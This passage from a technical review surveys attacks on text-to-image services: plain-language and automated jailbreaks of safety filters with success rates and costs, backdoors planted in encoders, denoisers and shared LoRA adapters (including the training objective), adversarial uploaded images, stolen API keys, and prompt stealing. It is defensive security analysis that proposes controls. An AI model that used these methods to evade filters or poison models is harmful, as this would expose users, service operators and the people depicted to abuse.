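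Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, studied users who rely on ordinary language alone, without software, a view of the model or technical training. The highest success rate across the systems they tested, which included Google's Gemini and Stable Diffusion 1.4, was 74.47%. They also compared plain wording with computer-optimised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, counting an attempt as successful if at least one of four images got through. The best kind of plain wording averaged 71.50%, and the best optimised method averaged 86.56%.

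On Stable Diffusion 1.4, optimisation raised an attacker's success rate by about 15 percentage points. That model dates from 2022 and has few safeguards, so we can't infer much from this comparison about the gap on a current commercial service, where plain wording might fail far more often.

### Prompts that pass from hand to hand

A user who finds a prompt that gets past the filter can share it with others. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) includes this in an early threat model for image services. Its adversary has black-box access to a hosted model, pays for each query, and can tell when the filter refuses a prompt, for instance because the service returns a black image.

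Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways of using this access. In a one-time attack, the adversary searches for a new prompt for each picture. In a reuse attack, the adversary uses a prompt that they or someone else found earlier. Reuse saves the work of searching and avoids the long run of queries that might expose the adversary. But it is less reliable, because a prompt that worked with one draw of random noise may fail with the next.

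By 2025, people were trading adversarial prompts in public. *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (Drecksler, 2025) reports that members of a Reddit forum exchanged tips for getting past the safeguards of Google's and OpenAI's image tools until Reddit banned the forum. But most people who copy prompts do so innocently, and OpenAI made shared prompts a feature of ChatGPT Images 2.5, so an operator cannot treat copying as suspicious in itself.

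The British security company Mindgard showed in June 2026 that a slightly altered version of a widely shared joke prompt could make ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised pictures, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. The prompt did not specify what the pictures should show. The Indian Express reports that even the original joke could produce sexualised images, so some people who copied it presumably got them without trying to attack ChatGPT.

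Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe somebody at OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company added safeguards against "this type of prompt" and planned to have ChatGPT ask a clarifying question in such cases. The researchers made further small changes and still obtained disturbing pictures. The case shows that the safeguards could fail and that one repair was too narrow, but the BBC report gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often a user would succeed.

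In July, Mindgard found that the prompt also worked on Grok. When journalists tried it, Grok repeatedly refused, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, which fits the warning from Yang and colleagues about randomness. Someone who reuses a prompt may therefore still leave a record of refusals, though a much shorter one than the person who found the prompt.

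Prompts copied from social media also produced fake identity documents in an audit by AI or Not, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated content. The company tried prompts that had circulated on X since April on 16 image models and obtained a document in 69 of 75 attempts (92%). In the title of its press release, *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), it misreports this share of attempts as a share of models. It counted documents "of some quality", but only five of the models produced documents good enough to deceive a person.

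The audit's more useful finding is that ChatGPT and Recraft refused to make identity documents for minors in their consumer apps but produced them when the same request came through the API. A borrowed prompt can therefore fail in the app but work through the API. Operators can address this by enforcing the same prohibitions in both.

### Paying for a search

An automated search is the most expensive way to attack a hosted service, and until recently there was little evidence that it worked against current ones. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) describes how White Circle, an AI security company, tested this by having one language model write prompts and another score the resulting pictures. The researchers used a public model to write the prompts and did not train it further.

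They spent 2,500 image requests on each service to find approaches that worked and another 1,500 to exploit the best five. Each prompt received three tries, and it counted as a success if at least one of the three images broke the rules. The main tests concerned nudity, which all the services prohibit. These are the results from the second stage:

| Image model | Success according to the automated judge | Success confirmed by people |
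|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 5.06% | 3.27% |

News reports tended to quote the 13% figure, which is for DALL·E 3, a model from 2023, although Infobae's headline applies it to ChatGPT. The confirmed rate for GPT-Image-2 was about one prompt in thirty. Nudity was also among the harder subjects to elicit. On GPT-Image-2, the researchers estimated success rates of 19.1% for graphic violence and 31.0% for hateful images, but their annotators agreed less about what counted in those categories, and the estimate for hate rests on one annotator's labels.

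Older automated methods fared much worse. Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced three of them, including SneakyPrompt, and found no human-confirmed successes against DALL·E 3. A more recent method appeared to work for 17 of 33 prompts according to its own nudity detector, but a stricter judge accepted only 3 of the 990 images. These were best-effort reproductions, and the original developers might have done better. Still, the results suggest that much of the earlier literature overstates what an attacker using optimisation could achieve against a commercial service.

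Weak judges affect the plain-language results too. Mustafa and colleagues used three automated judges on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including one called Q16. When Kharlapenko and colleagues compared a version of Q16 with human labels on four newer services, it detected from 9% to 81% of the explicit images, depending on the service. The 15-point advantage of optimised prompts is therefore quite uncertain.

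After the paper appeared in September, White Circle tested two newer models and found both easier to get past than their predecessors. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports a rate of 20.7% for Google's Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5%, and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3%. The earlier rates match the human-confirmed figures in the paper, but EURweb does not make clear whether people also confirmed the newer ones. If the newer rates came from the automated judge, they should be compared with its earlier rates of 15.8% and 5.1%. The increases would then be much smaller, and OpenAI's might be due to chance.

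White Circle offers two unproven explanations for the decline, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put capability ahead of security. The first explanation has some independent support. In the TwoHamsters tests, models that follow instructions better drew more harmful combinations, and OpenAI built the safeguards for Images 2.5 on the same foundations as those for Images 2.0. With similar safeguards, a better image model would produce a recognisable picture from more of the odd prompts that get through.

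This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding of no significant difference between the two generations. OpenAI used fixed prompts on the larger model, Sunburst, while White Circle tested Flare with a search that adapted to each refusal. An operator needs to run a new search against each new model to learn how well it resists a paying adversary.

Such a search is inexpensive. Meow Apps puts the price of an image at about $0.19 for GPT-Image-2 and $0.04 for Nano Banana 2, so 4,000 requests would cost $760 on the first and $160 on the second, or less if the service does not charge for blocked prompts. The two stages together would yield roughly 29 confirmed successes on GPT-Image-2, at about $26 each, and 95 on Nano Banana 2, at about $1.70 each. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that ran the prompt-writing model and the fees for the automated judge.

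Searching for adversarial prompts is also easy to notice. In the first stage against GPT-Image-2, more than 98% of about 830 prompts failed. Some of the failures were harmless pictures rather than refusals, but few honest customers would have a record like that. The obvious control is to limit how many refusals each account can accumulate. An adversary might spread the queries over several accounts, including stolen ones, but this slows the search and gives the operator a pattern to look for across accounts.

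### Preparing elsewhere, or doing without the service

An adversary can avoid that exposure by practising on a surrogate model. Yang and colleagues allow their adversary unlimited white-box queries to a local copy of at least the text encoder. The copy can be exact for Stable Diffusion, whose encoder is public. DALL·E 2's encoder was private, so the adversary had to use a similar public one and hope the results would carry over.

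Published attack prompts seldom work against current services. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested 2,048 that other researchers had developed against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with added filters. About 0.8% got past DALL·E 3, by an automated judge's count, and none got past GPT-Image-2. In another experiment, they kept the image model the same and changed only the strictness of the moderation. Two automated attackers trained against lenient moderation succeeded in 8.3% and 13.0% of attempts under that setting, but never under the strict one. A surrogate system can therefore be a poor guide to the real service if its moderation differs, even when its image model is a close copy. This gives operators reason to keep their filter settings private and change them from time to time.

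Someone who runs an open model can remove the filter $F$ and the checker $C$. In the notation of the earlier formula, this leaves $S(p) = M(p)$, so the system returns whatever the model draws. This user can describe the picture plainly and doesn't need an adversarial prompt. IBTimes UK reports that AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image editors on Hugging Face with one direct request to undress a person, and that seven complied.

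Controls on open models have to work before or after the moment of use. A developer can keep some kinds of picture out of the training data, though someone with a copy of the model and enough skill can train it further. A site that hosts models can check the prompts sent to the copies running on its own machines, as AI Forensics urges Hugging Face to do. Legislators can ban the tools themselves. Vergnolle notes that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the beginning of December 2026. None of these controls lets anyone see a picture that a person makes and keeps at home.

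The availability of open models also limits what we can infer from attacks on hosted services. A determined person with a suitable computer has little reason to spend $760 on ChatGPT, unless the hosted model draws something more convincingly than open models can. The remaining users, who lack the equipment or the patience, are the easiest for a hosted service's filters to stop.

### Whether real adversaries need optimisation

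Documented cases of harm by real users support the view that adversaries rarely use optimisation. Grok's users typed what they wanted. Visitors to the decoy editors mostly did the same, and members of the Reddit forum exchanged tips. Even the professionals at Mindgard got their result by altering a joke. Researchers ran the large automated searches on record.

That record is somewhat lopsided, since a user who ran a quiet search and kept the results would not appear in it. But the better reason for doubt is that only one person has to do the searching. Let $S_0$ be the price of a search, $N$ the number of people who share its result, $c$ the price of one attempt and $r$ the chance that an attempt with the shared prompt succeeds. The average cost for each person who wants one picture is then

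$$\text{cost per person} = \frac{S_0}{N} + \frac{c}{r}.$$

If the search costs $760, each image costs $0.19, and the prompt works one time in five, a user who searches alone pays about $761. If a thousand people share the prompt and split the cost of the search, each pays $0.76 for the search and $0.95 for the attempts, or $1.71 in all. Most of them would look like ordinary users with a borrowed prompt, and a count of adversaries by method would include only one optimiser.

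White Circle has withheld its working prompts and strategies but said it would publish the code so that developers could repeat the tests and repair their systems. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a strategy from one search can also be the starting point for a search against another service. A forum could therefore come to rely on automated search even if almost none of its members knew how to run one. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened with image services, and there is little need for it as long as plain rewording succeeds as often as Mustafa and colleagues report.

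The formula also shows that the operator can make the attack more expensive by learning to recognise the shared prompt and its close variants. If this lowers $r$ from one in five to one in a hundred, the cost per person rises from $1.71 to $19.76. Each picture then takes about a hundred attempts, nearly all of them failures that the operator can see. The fix has to cover the variants, which OpenAI's first response to Mindgard's prompt did not, and be in place before the prompt has spread.

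## Third parties who can alter the prompt, the model or the account

In the cases so far, the person who typed the prompt wanted a picture that the operator forbade. A third party can instead interfere with someone else's request, in which case the user may be innocent and is often the victim. Refusing the request is enough when the user is malicious, but a good control has to do more when the user is innocent. If the service refuses because a stranger tampered with the prompt or the model, the user still goes without the picture and may blame the service.

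A third party can also alter a model file months before a stranger types the prompt that triggers the attack.

### Copied prompts and prompt-enhancement tools

A third party who controls only the text acts just before the request reaches the service. The browser extension that turned a white dog black is one example. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) add prompts copied from untrusted sources and prompt-enhancement tools, which expand a short request and can insert a rare string that remains in the final prompt. They assume that both occur but do not measure how often.

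If nobody has altered the model, the intermediary can attack only through the wording of the prompt, which users can read. In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) examined the texts that earlier evasion methods produce and found that most contained forbidden concepts, garbled strings or invented words. They argue that innocent users would refuse to submit such text. That seems right for computer-optimised prompts, but less so for prompts in plain language, such as the widely shared joke prompt that Mindgard altered.

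An enhancement tool can add a meaningless string to a prompt with less chance of being noticed than if the string were in a prompt the user copied, because the user may never look at what the tool adds. The operator's prompt filter is unlikely to catch the string, since it breaks no policy. The user could notice it if the interface displayed the final text and marked the additions. The string does little by itself, but it becomes dangerous when someone has also altered the model to respond to it.

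### Three depths of access

A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) compares backdoors at three depths of a text-to-image model. Its hypothetical scenario is a fast-food company that pays a technology company to put its brand into generated images. The triggers were the ordinary words "burger", "coffee" and "drink", so users could set off the backdoor without anyone adding a trigger to their prompts. When a user asked for a coffee, a Starbucks logo appeared on the cup.

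The surface attack needs access only to the tokenizer, where a hidden rule adds or substitutes tokens. The shallow attack changes the text encoder's weights, and the deep attack changes the denoiser's. For the shallow and deep attacks, the researchers retrained the relevant component on 250 branded images of each product. They generated about 21,000 images with three models. In each cell below, the first success rate is the share of images that a classifier labelled as the brand, given the choice of the brand, the plain product or anything else. The second is the share whose automatic caption named the brand.

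| Model | Surface: tokenizer | Shallow: text encoder | Deep: denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 47.2% / 11.8% | 87.9% / 39.4% | 75.7% / 25.0% |
| Kandinsky | 69.8% / 20.5% | 68.7% / 25.1% | 59.8% / 29.0% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 87.5% / 34.3% | 71.4% / 17.1% | 66.8% / 7.8% |

The two measures differ widely. A forced choice among three labels may exaggerate the brand's presence, while a short caption can easily leave out a logo. The classifier also found the brands in roughly 14%, 17% and 22% of pictures from unaltered models, as inferred from the reported increases.

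Deeper access did not make the attack stronger. On DeepFloyd-IF the surface attack did best, because the model had already learned the brands in its original training and a prompt that named them was enough. Depth matters more for detection. A programmer can find the surface attack's hidden rule by comparing the typed text with the resulting token numbers, although Vice and colleagues expect that most people would miss it inside a large software package. The shallow and deep attacks change only the weights and leave no rule to find. In the fast-food scenario the operator is part of the scheme, so someone outside would have to discover it.

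### Backdoors in the text encoder

Developers often treat text encoders as interchangeable and download one that somebody else has prepared. In *Rickrolling the Artist* (2023), Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting showed the risk by retraining the encoder of an early Stable Diffusion model so that a single foreign letter in the prompt, one that looks like an English letter, changed the whole picture.

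Chen, Jeong and colleagues build on this method, which has two training aims. Let $E_{\text{old}}$ be the original encoder and $E_{\text{new}}$ the copy that the attacker retrains. For a clean prompt $v$, let $v'$ be the same prompt with the trigger in it, and $y$ a prompt for the picture that the attacker wants. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(E_{\text{new}}(v),\, E_{\text{old}}(v)\big)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(E_{\text{new}}(v'),\, E_{\text{old}}(y)\big)\big]$$

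where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The first term rewards normal behaviour: without the trigger, the new encoder should compute the same embedding as the old one. The second term rewards the backdoor. If $v'$ is "a dog on the bench" plus the trigger and $y$ is "a bird on the bench", the new encoder learns to compute the bird's embedding from the dog's sentence. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two aims. The denoiser works exactly as before, and draws a bird because it has received the embedding of a bird.

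Newer models use several encoders, so an attacker who alters only one may be hindered by the others. Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3, which has two CLIP encoders and a much larger one called T5-XXL. For each type of change, they looked for the smallest set of encoders they could alter and still do as well as altering all three. They then repeated the attack with an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged.

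| What the trigger changes | Encoders altered | Success with full retraining | Success with an adapter | Adapter's size relative to all three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 0.20% |
| One object | The larger CLIP encoder | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
| The style | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% | 100% | 0.14% |
| An action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

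Extra encoders therefore protect mainly against attacks that replace the whole picture, and only partly, because altering just the two CLIP encoders still succeeded 70% of the time. An attacker who wants to swap a dog for a cat needs to alter only one of the three encoders. Automated judges scored these results on small sets of prompts, so differences of a point or two between columns mean little.

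Ordinary quality tests would not reveal the change. One common measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower score means a closer match. The clean model scored 24.46, and the models with poisoned adapters scored between 24.29 and 25.01. A better check is to compare the encoder file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one its original publisher lists before deploying it, because any retraining changes the fingerprint. This works only for a standard public encoder, since a customised one has no trusted original.

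### Triggers defined by meaning

Defenders have also built detectors that examine each prompt as the model processes it. One looks for abnormal patterns in cross-attention, another varies the prompt and checks whether the images stay unusually similar, and a third looks for single tokens with an outsized effect in the first denoising steps. These detectors work best when the trigger is a particular word or character.

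In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a combination of subject, action, object and scene as the trigger, with no fixed wording. If the combination were a dog chasing a ball on a beach, "a ball rolls along the shore with a dog in pursuit" should activate it, but "a dog on a beach" should not. They edit the part of the denoiser that computes keys and values from the text embedding and leave the text encoder unchanged.

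A short inequality explains why paraphrases work. Let $c$ and $c'$ be the embeddings of two prompts and $W_K$ the matrix that turns an embedding into keys. Then

$$\lVert W_K c - W_K c' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W_K \rVert \, \lVert c - c' \rVert .$$

Prompts with the same meaning tend to have similar embeddings, so their keys and values must also be similar, and a change the attacker makes for one wording largely carries over to the others. The inequality does not guarantee similar keys or values for prompts with distant embeddings. To keep the backdoor from spreading to incomplete versions of the scene, training also penalises any change in how the model handles them.

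The attack succeeded on every prompt tested, and the three kinds of detector caught between 2% and 25.8% of the triggered prompts. Those detectors look for signs of a fixed trigger, so this result does not show that detection is impossible. Because any paraphrase can set off the trigger, a user might do so by accident, and image checkers or user complaints might then expose it. An attacker can make such accidents rare by choosing an unusual scene.

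### Altered models that respond to ordinary requests

Wu, Yu and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion so that an innocent prompt such as "a photo of a cat" produced a hateful meme, in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023, presented at USENIX Security 2025). The attacker could choose a prompt that members of a particular community are likely to type. In this threat model, the attack harms both the user who sees the picture and the owner of the service, who downloaded the model or paid a contractor to fine-tune it and is blamed for the result.

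The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 pictures of a meme, each paired with the innocent prompt. They then generated 100 images for each case and used an image encoder to measure how closely these resembled the meme. Twenty pictures were enough for all four memes they tried, and five were enough for some.

However, an attack on the cat prompt also made requests for dogs, aeroplanes and trucks produce pictures that resembled the meme. The effect was stronger for concepts that the original model drew similarly to cats. For one meme, the model's FID rose from about 40 to about 92, a loss of quality that an attentive owner would almost certainly notice. A refined attack limited the spread and brought the FID down to about 49, while the cat prompt still produced the meme. A quality test would therefore detect the original attack much more reliably than the refined one.

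Testing random prompts is reasonable when the trigger is a common subject. If one test prompt in a hundred mentions a cat, a tester who tries 300 prompts has a 95% chance of trying at least one that does ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). If the trigger is a secret string, the chance is practically zero however many ordinary prompts the tester tries.

The tester must also recognise the picture as harmful. Wu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's built-in checker classifies one well-known hateful meme as safe, and that a classifier that was over 90% accurate on unsafe images in general was only 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. They recommend that owners check generated pictures against an up-to-date collection of such memes, and retrain the model on any prompt that users report. Retraining without knowing the prompt may not help. When the researchers fine-tuned a poisoned model on ten pictures of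 a cartoon car, the cat prompt still produced images with over 75% similarity to the meme.

No one, inside or outside the targeted communities, judged the pictures. The similarity scores show that the model reproduced the memes' features, but they don't measure how many viewers would recognise them or be hurt by them.

### Poisoned adapters

Few people build or replace a whole model, but many download adapters. The commonest type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores a change to a layer's weights as the product of two thin matrices:

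$$W' = W + \alpha B A$$

$W$ is the original weight matrix and $\alpha$ is a strength that the user can adjust. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain only 16,000. The files are small enough to share easily, and users mix several to combine, for example, a painting style with a character. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 868,069 adapters trained in a month on Civitai, one of the main sharing sites.

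Researchers have studied an adversary who copies a popular adapter, hides a backdoor in it and offers the copy for free. In one version, the victims are ordinary users. The adapter draws in the promised style, but when a prompt contains the trigger, a common word such as "sportswear", it adds a brand's logo or a link to a phishing site to the picture. In the other version, the attacker or a paying customer types the trigger to generate content that the site prohibits. The victim is the site, which unknowingly hosts and runs the adapter.

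Across five adapters for each purpose, the logo appeared in 91% to 96% of triggered pictures, the phishing link in 86% to 98%, and the prohibited content in 85% to 100%. GPT-4o judged the pictures first. People then carefully rechecked those it had marked as failures but only skimmed the rest, which was more likely to raise the success rates than to lower them. Earlier methods, adapted to the same small files and small training sets, never exceeded a 7.4% success rate.

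The researchers also uploaded adapters with the logo and phishing attacks to Civitai and to Liblib, a Chinese site. Both sites accepted them. The sites checked the preview pictures and descriptions and looked for copies of existing files, but did not examine what the weights do. On Civitai's image generator, the attacks succeeded in 85% to 100% of cases.

Chen, Li and colleagues compare the spread of such an adapter to that of a virus, because users merge adapters and upload the results. The evidence for this is partial. The attacks still worked every time after up to five merges in equal proportions. When a harmless adapter had one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one, the phishing attack's success rate fell to between 22% and 75%, depending on the prompt. The researchers made all these merges themselves, and they kept the poisoned uploads private and deleted them afterwards,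 so no outsider passed one on. In a pilot, innocent-looking variants of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads in a day, which makes it plausible that users would download a poisoned adapter but doesn't show that they would merge it and upload the result.

Users might notice the attack because the logo sometimes appears without its trigger. This was rare in most tests, but on Civitai it happened 8% to 24% of the time, depending on the sampling method. A person who keeps getting a sports logo in unrelated images may well become suspicious, though they might take it for a quirk of the model.

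Scanning an adapter's weights could help a site decide which adapters to run through a battery of test prompts, but it produces too many false alarms for automatic rejection. Chen, Li and colleagues trained an existing detector on 200 clean and 200 poisoned adapters and tested it on 100 others, half of them poisoned. Its accuracy was at best 84%, and 78% when the test adapters had a hidden purpose that was absent from the training set. The researchers conclude that an attacker could probably evade it with a new purpose. But in both of those tests the detector caught every poisoned adapter. Its only errors were false alarms, on 16 of the 50 clean adapters in the first test and 22 in the second. At the lower rate, a scan of every adapter trained on Civitai in a month would produce about 278,000 false alarms.

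The researchers contacted both sites twice. Each acknowledged the findings but gave no detailed plans to fix the problem.

### Altered pictures that innocent users upload

Many services accept a picture along with the text, such as a painting whose style the user wants to imitate. Stable Diffusion and similar models do this with a module called an image-prompt adapter. An image encoder, usually a public one, computes features from the picture, and the adapter feeds them to the denoiser alongside the text embedding.

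In the attack that Chen, Dong and Xie studied, a third party tries to make the operator of a service look bad. The third party takes a picture from the web, makes changes too small for people to see, and posts the altered copy where others will find it. The painting still looks harmless, but the encoder computes features like those of a sexual image. An innocent user who downloads the copy and submits it gets sexual content or a refusal that makes no sense. The third party needs access to the public encoder and a place to post pictures, but never has to use the service.

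In the main tests, no colour value in the picture changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The result depended heavily on how much influence the user gave the picture relative to the text. With the picture's influence at a quarter of full strength, a nudity detector flagged 2% to 21% of outputs across five combinations of model and adapter, and at full strength it flagged 54% to 81%. With unaltered pictures, it never flagged more than 2%. A virtual fitting room, which shows a shopper wearing a garment from a photograph, produced nudity in 56.2% of cases.

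These figures come from the kind of detector that services use to check images. A service using such a detector would have withheld the flagged pictures, so many users would have received a refusal instead of a nude. Chen, Dong and Xie count this as a success for the attacker too, because the user still concludes that the service produces indecent pictures from innocent ones.

They also assumed that the altered picture reaches the user without any loss of quality. Many websites compress or resize uploads, which may erase some of the changes. And the user has to pick the altered copy from among many clean ones, but the experiments did not measure how likely that is.

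Several defences stopped some of the sexual content, but most could not give the user the picture they had asked for. A check on the uploaded picture can measure how close its features are to the word "nudity". In one setup, the average similarity was 0.169 for clean pictures and 0.296 for altered ones, with standard deviations of 0.028 and 0.011. A threshold of 0.24 would separate the two groups well, at least until attackers learned to stay below it, but the innocent user would still be refused. Methods that suppress a concept inside the model had a similar limitation, and their strongest settings made the model follow harmless pictures less closely.

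The most useful defence was an image encoder trained to compute nearly the same features from a picture and its altered copies. With this encoder, the model produced less sexual content and recovered some of what the user wanted. The encoder counters the third party's alteration before false features reach the denoiser. However, it made the outputs somewhat less faithful to clean pictures, and it may not withstand kinds of alteration that its training did not cover.

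### Stolen accounts

Researchers staged all the attacks on encoders, adapters and uploaded pictures described above, but stolen accounts have led to a court case. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group behind the misuse, which the company calls Storm-2139.

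Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that February, names four defendants and alleges that a group generated thousands of harmful images. According to Microsoft, members of the group collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts. They altered what the service would do and resold access, with instructions for making prohibited pictures such as sexual images of celebrities. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and the buyers made the pictures.

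The credentials included API keys, which work like passwords that a customer's software sends with each request. A stolen key that is still valid passes a login check. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that customers' keys were producing illicit content, then investigated and found that the keys were stolen. The images seem to have led Microsoft to the theft. Microsoft's complaint also lists three users who entered its systems but apparently made nothing that broke its terms. A content check would probably have missed them, although a customer might have noticed an unexpected bill.

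When an attacker uses a customer's stolen key, it makes more sense to cancel the key and issue a new one than to close the account. Closing the account works against an ordinary malicious user, but here it would cut off a business whose only mistake, if any, was leaving the key in public code. Customers can reduce the damage in advance by setting spending limits and accepting requests only from their own networks.

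A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. Members then speculated about who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One message described a server with more than 3,500 users that used stolen keys to send requests, though Microsoft does not confirm that figure. The company sees the reaction as proof of a strong deterrent. The seizure disrupted the group, but a few weeks of quarrelling is weak evidence that its customers gave up, particularly since they could look for another seller.

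| Third party | Point of access | Victim | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a copied prompt, or maker of an enhancement tool | The text, before it reaches the service | The user | Display the final prompt and mark additions |
| Supplier of altered software | The tokenizer | The user, and the operator if unaware | Compare typed text with the resulting tokens |
| Supplier of an altered encoder or model | The weights, before deployment | The user and the service owner | Compare file fingerprints with the publisher's; check finished pictures; act on complaints |
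| Publisher of a poisoned adapter | A file that users download and merge | The user, or the site that hosts the file | Scan weights, then run test prompts on suspicious files; record which adapters went into a merge |
| Person who posts altered pictures | A picture that the user uploads | The user and the operator's reputation | An image encoder that resists small alterations; a check on uploads |
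| Thief or reseller of credentials | A customer's account | The customer, the operator and the people depicted | Replace exposed keys; limit spending and networks; monitor content and unusual use |

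## Scripts that collect prompts, images and training data

The people who used stolen Microsoft keys wanted new pictures. Others run scripts to collect existing data, such as the prompts behind a gallery's pictures or the photographs in a training set. These scripts are usually called "scrapers", whether the person running them is the attacker or the victim. A script that copies a gallery may harm the gallery's owner. A crawler that gathers training pictures from the web may pick up pictures that a stranger planted, which makes the company running the crawler the victim. Artists who plant such pictures, however, regard the crawling as the attack.

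### Recovering a prompt from its picture

On PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, sellers display a sample picture and charge for the text that produced it. A buyer can change the subject of the prompt and keep the style. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, estimate that the top 50 sellers earned $186,525 from about 45,000 prompts in nine months, or roughly $4 each. Their paper is the first large study of whether someone could work out the prompt from the sample picture without paying.

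To get training examples, the researchers sent 5,000 prompts from a public list to the search interface of Lexica, a gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures. Each query returned 50 pictures with their prompts, and 61,467 pairs remained after cleaning. A typical prompt had a subject and about 11 modifiers, short phrases such as "highly detailed" that set the style. The researchers trained one network to describe the subject and another to recognise the modifiers. They followed Lexica's terms and told the company about their work.

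They scored the recovered modifiers by dividing the number that appear in both prompts by the number that appear in either. The average score was 0.43, equivalent to two lists of ten modifiers sharing six. The best existing tool scored 0.01. Two people also rated how closely the regenerated pictures resembled the originals. The average rating was 4.45 out of 5, but it covered only ten originals.

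Many later methods add a search, in which a program generates a picture from a candidate prompt, compares it with the target and adjusts the text. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, state the problem in a form equivalent to

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p} \; \mathcal{L}\big(M(p, s),\, I_0\big)$$

where $I_0$ is the target picture and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much two pictures differ. $M(p,s)$ is the picture that the model draws from prompt $p$ with seed $s$, the number from which the software computes the starting noise. This resembles the formula for disguised prompts, but without the requirement that the text should read as something else. A stolen prompt is therefore not normally an adversarial prompt. It describes a permitted picture, and the harm is to the person who wrote it.

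*PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needed only black-box access to an image model and about 200 generated pictures per target. In a test on 50 pictures from unknown models, its regenerated pictures had a CLIP similarity to the targets of 0.863, against 0.803 for the best competitor. But its search maximised CLIP similarity, which gave it an advantage on that measure. On a separate measure of visual difference, where lower is better, it scored 0.622 and the best competitor 0.627. Its prompts were about as close to the originals as those GPT-4o wrote when asked for a prompt (0.545 against 0.544).

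Mächtle and colleagues offer a possible explanation. The usual measures of difference depend more on the seed than on the modifiers, so a search with the wrong seed reveals little about the wording. Several popular programs use at most $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) seeds. By trying every seed, the researchers could recover the seeds of about 95% of pictures shared on Civitai, taking 140 minutes per picture. With the seed known, their search reproduced the target pictures 8% to 11% more closely than earlier methods.

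The attacker must know the exact model and its settings, which is realistic for open models but doubtful for ChatGPT. In principle, the repair is simply to use a larger range of seeds, since searching $2^{64}$ of them at the same speed would take over a million years. No repair can protect pictures that are already public. Hugging Face, which maintains one of the affected programs, acknowledged the problem but planned no immediate change.

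Rate limits do little against prompt stealing, because attackers can do most of the searching on their own machines. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, searched with a local open model and sent no queries to the service that had made the picture. They tested 24 pictures from real marketplaces and counted a success when the recovered prompt was close enough in meaning to the original. Their method succeeded in 54% to 63% of cases, depending on the open model, compared with 31% to 38% for the method of Shen and colleagues. Combining the results from several pictures in the same style raised the rates to 79% and 75%, so sellers who display several samples of one style make their prompts easier to steal.

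A limit on queries can still slow the collection of training examples. It may also hinder attempts to recover a reusable template from a set of similar pictures, since *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that some of those methods need a great many queries. Changes to the sample picture have helped less. In one test by Li and colleagues, a visible watermark lowered the similarity of the regenerated pictures only from 0.911 to 0.887. Shen and colleagues had more success with a small, calculated alteration, but it worked less well once the attacker adapted.

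### Copying a gallery overnight

On 2 March 2024 the image service Midjourney had a long outage, during which users could not see the images in their galleries. Business Today's *Midjourney accuses Stability AI employees of scraping its data* (2024) relays a report by The Verge that Midjourney blamed the outage on "botnet-like activity from paid accounts". The company said it had traced several of these accounts to a member of the data team at Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, who had tried to take all of its prompt and image pairs. Midjourney banned all Stability AI employees indefinitely and said it would ban the staff of any company that used "aggressive automation" or caused an outage.

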